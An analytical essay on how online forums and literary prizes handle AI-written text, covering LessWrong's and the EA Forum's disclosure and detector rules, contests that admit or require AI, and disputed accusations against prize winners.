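Forums have a practical reason for rules about AI text, because a post now takes much less time to write than to read. If someone generates a post in two minutes and 200 people each spend five minutes on it before realising that it contains nothing useful, those readers lose almost 17 hours in total. A long, well-organised post used to be some evidence of effort, as a good cover letter was. One LessWrong user calls writing something yourself "a proof-of-work" that models greatly reduce.

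The moderators of the EA Forum report seeing many posts that look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, surrounded by repetition. Book publishing may have the same problem on a larger scale. Self-Publishing Advice, a website for independent authors, describes a chart in which AI-generated books have caught up with other titles at around 150,000 a month. Any such count depends on how its makers identified AI-generated books.

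LessWrong used to allow help from an AI model if authors spent at least one minute on every 50 words, verified everything, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice the last condition worked as a ban, and the moderators admit they enforced it very inconsistently on established users.

Since March 2026 the site has required authors to put model output in marked blocks that name the model. This includes text that a model wrote and a person edited, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited. It doesn't include a person's text that a model lightly edited, or facts and arguments that authors found with a model's help and put in their own words. A detector scans everything outside the blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold.

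The moderators' main argument is that AI text is not testimony. They add that models often change what a text claims when they edit it, for example by inserting qualifiers, and that authors don't always notice. An author who is asked why she is so confident of something may then have to admit that she isn't, and that the model wrote the sentence.

The AI researcher Neel Nanda objected that the rule treats very different uses of AI the same way. He often dictates a full draft, has Gemini turn it into prose using samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. As he read the rule, he would have had to mark several of his most popular posts as model output, and readers would have taken them for slop. The moderators replied that his posts were fine because the detector wouldn't have flagged them and he could defend their claims.

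That verdict is sensible, but an author couldn't have predicted it from the rule's wording. The moderators define "substantially" as "We'll know it when we see it." One of them later drew the line between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a piece as fully as if they had written it themselves. The moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard, but didn't trust authors to apply it, because even experienced users often misjudged how much of a text was still theirs.

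The EA Forum stopped relying on authors to declare their AI use. Some who had used AI only for research added unnecessary notes, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note saying they had edited it substantially. Since 3 July 2026 the site has run each post through the AI detector Pangram and labelled it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or left it unlabelled. Authors can see the label while drafting and can dispute it with the moderators. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would go unlabelled. Readers decide whether to open a labelled post, though the moderators also make low-quality posts less visible.

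Labeling texts with a detector spares authors from interpreting a rule, but a detector measures only wording. One user pointed out that someone could accept a model's mistaken research, restate it in her own words and get no label, while someone who had checked every claim and reworked a model's draft many times would get one. The label is therefore more useful to readers who want a person's own words than to readers who want to avoid errors.

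The failure of the earlier declarations fits what Fang and colleagues found when they asked people about imagined cases. If a writer let the model take the lead, people answering as readers thought disclosure more necessary, but people answering as writers thought it less necessary. Writers may therefore feel least need to disclose in some of the cases that readers most want to know about. Both groups thought disclosure more necessary when much of the model's text went straight into the final version. Neither the writer's effort nor the text's purpose (to teach, to entertain or to help readers assess its author) had a significant effect.

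Writers also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, since they expect readers to think less of labelled work, and the label experiments suggest that they are right. When readers mark down an honestly labelled text for no good reason, they make other writers a little less likely to be honest.

### Prizes that admit AI

Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award accepts entries by non-humans if the organisers can contact a guardian or agent. Its judges receive no personal information about entrants. *日経「星新一賞」グランプリにしゃみずい氏* (2026), an announcement by Nikkei, the organiser, reports that the latest round drew 2,107 entries, of which the organisers counted 491 as partly made by AI. The year before, they had counted 93 out of 1,657. Entries without AI rose only from 1,564 to 1,616, so AI-assisted work accounts for most of the growth.

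Three of the four winners in the general division, including the grand prize winner, had used AI. If the judges had drawn four winners at random from a pool in which 23% of entries used AI, the chance of getting at least three AI-assisted winners would have been about 4%. But the 23% includes a junior division, where AI use may be rarer, so the share among adult entrants was probably higher. The winners' use of AI also varied, from a single invented name in *Genome Tower* to rewritten ChatGPT material in *Erinnerung*. According to Yu, the third AI-assisted winner, En Shijima, described the work as more like "choosing" than "writing". The results show that AI-assisted stories can win, but they are weak evidence of how good a model's own stories are.

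The rules for this round limited each person to one entry. Such a limit matters when people can produce stories quickly with AI. Yu reports that Kamome Ashizawa, a winner in 2022, made 101 stories with AI in three weeks. The winning story was mostly Ashizawa's own writing, and the other hundred were mostly machine-generated.

France's Prix Pascal (2026) goes further and requires entrants to use AI. They submit a manuscript of 300,000 characters (roughly 50,000 words), a two-page statement of the initial idea, and a technical file listing the model and prompts. The five jurors don't see entrants' names. Dancey-Downs describes the winner as "written by a large language model" and suggests that someone could win by typing a prompt into ChatGPT. Euronews' *Prix Pascal* (2026) calls the entries books "co-written with AI", which is closer to the organisers' description.

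The manifesto of the Prix Pascal states that a machine's ability to write a text proves nothing, and that the prize rewards what an author achieves beyond it. The jury is to look for creativity and a new method, described well enough for other writers to reuse. The founders announced the prize with the principle that only the work itself matters, but a jury that credits a new method is also judging how the work was made. In practice the founders seem to agree with philosophers such as Dutton that achievement is part of a work's worth, and to disagree with their critics about whether directing a model can be an achievement.

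The manifesto also argues that AI makes writing more inclusive, because command of written French depends on schooling, free time, the language spoken at home and health, while imagination doesn't. On this view, a model lets a dyslexic storyteller compete, and shifts the skill from phrasing to planning, choosing and rejecting. This is a good reason for such a prize to exist, but it doesn't show that other prizes should admit the same books, just as a separate race for wheelchair users doesn't oblige the organisers of a running race to merge the two.

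Since entrants declare their use of AI, nobody is deceived. The objections about consent and livelihoods still apply, and Dancey-Downs relies on the one about consent. The jury may also have had too little time to read the entries. The published calendar puts both the deadline and the choice of ten finalists at the end of November, with the award in early December. With only 40 entrants, the jury would have had two million words to read in a few days.

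In 2025, a web novel about a hero whose magic skill is tidying up won the grand prize and the readers' choice award in a contest run by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis. Its author said generative AI had produced a large majority of it. According to Yu, AlphaPolis then cancelled the printed edition and the comic adaptation, and changed its rules. Since readers had voted for the story, the publisher can hardly have thought they disliked it.

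### Prizes that accuse or clear their winners

In June 2026 the British edition of *Harper's Bazaar* published the winner of its short story competition, "Back and Forth" by Kavyta Kay. According to UnHerd (2026), the writer Nabeel Qureshi reported that a detector had found the story to be 100% AI-generated. In early July Harayda (2026) noted in *Letter from a Reader 7.7.26* that none of the six judges, who included the novelist Ruth Ozeki, appeared to have commented publicly. The accusation rests mainly on the detector, and no public finding has settled it.

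Harayda calls the story flat and schematic, which anyone can check by reading it and which would be a fault whoever wrote it. She also calls it what one might get by asking Claude or ChatGPT for such a story, but that is a guess about the source and adds nothing to the case against the prose.

Two other prizes investigated suspected AI use. After readers accused Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, of using AI, the director-general of the Commonwealth Foundation announced a review of the winning stories and the prize's procedures (Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*). Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that the reviewers examined drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines, and concluded that none of the winners had used AI. On 1 July Nazir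 won the overall prize, which had 7,806 entries.

The Caine Prize went through the same thing in the autumn. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of the winning story, by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, who denied using AI. According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), a month-long inquiry followed. Investigators interviewed the people involved and compared drafts and document timestamps. They established that Kundizeza had worked on the story for 27 hours, and let the award stand.

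*The Atlantic* defended its article by saying that the same detector had rated all 25 earlier winners as entirely human. That is a fair reason to ask questions, since tests on thousands of texts have also found few false flags. But a detector's score is based only on wording, so when it conflicts with a writer's drafts, the drafts deserve more weight because they record how the text was written.

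In September the Prix Goncourt, the leading French literary award, investigated a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien and dropped it from its longlist. His Canadian publisher, Boréal, ended its contract with him in October. An outside review had reportedly found signs of AI in the data attached to his working files, though Boréal said it still didn't know how much AI he had used, according to Yu. Orélien denies that AI wrote any of the book and told the press he had used it for research. If that is true, a rule like LessWrong's would have allowed what he did.

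### Who bears the cost of a mistake

NPR notes that all of the writers accused in these prize scandals were nonwhite. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls this racism. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, argues that detectors are unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English. The usual evidence for this is a 2023 study by a Stanford researcher, which found that many detectors consistently misclassified non-native writers' samples as AI-generated. That study is older than Pangram, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no such errors.

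An accurate detector can still contribute to unfair treatment if people use it selectively. Suppose two groups of writers each publish 100 stories, and AI wrote five in each group. If suspicious readers test every story by the first group but only 20 by the second, they will find five AI stories in the first and about one in the second, even with no false flags. The public will conclude that the first group cheats five times as often. Running the detector on every entry, as the EA Forum does with posts, avoids this.

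Rules about AI can also be hardest on people who write in a second language. The EA Forum's moderators recommend that such writers use a model to correct their grammar, or even to redraft a post if they add a note saying so. The Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival's story contest bars entrants from using a model to "generate, edit, revise, summarize, or otherwise assist", according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). An entrant may still ask a friend who works in publishing to edit her story. That is consistent if the contest aims to keep a space for work that people make with other people, but if it aims to learn what each writer can do alone, it should restrict help from friends too.

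Some writers' groups would rather mark human work than machine work. In March 2026 the Society of Authors, the British writers' union, launched a "Human Authored" logo that members can put on their books. The logo doesn't stigmatize anyone by name, but it is only a promise, and a book without it may be by someone who never applied. In October the society helped launch a charter on the ethical use of AI, and withdrew from it about a week later when members protested.

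An accusation is hard to undo even when an inquiry rejects it. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still trust the detector's score over the investigators. Prizes that require human authors could reduce the harm by asking every shortlisted writer for drafts and notes before announcing a winner. Writers would lose some privacy, and the request would be awkward for those who compose in their heads or throw away their drafts. But it would apply equally to everyone on the shortlist and come before any public dispute about their writing.
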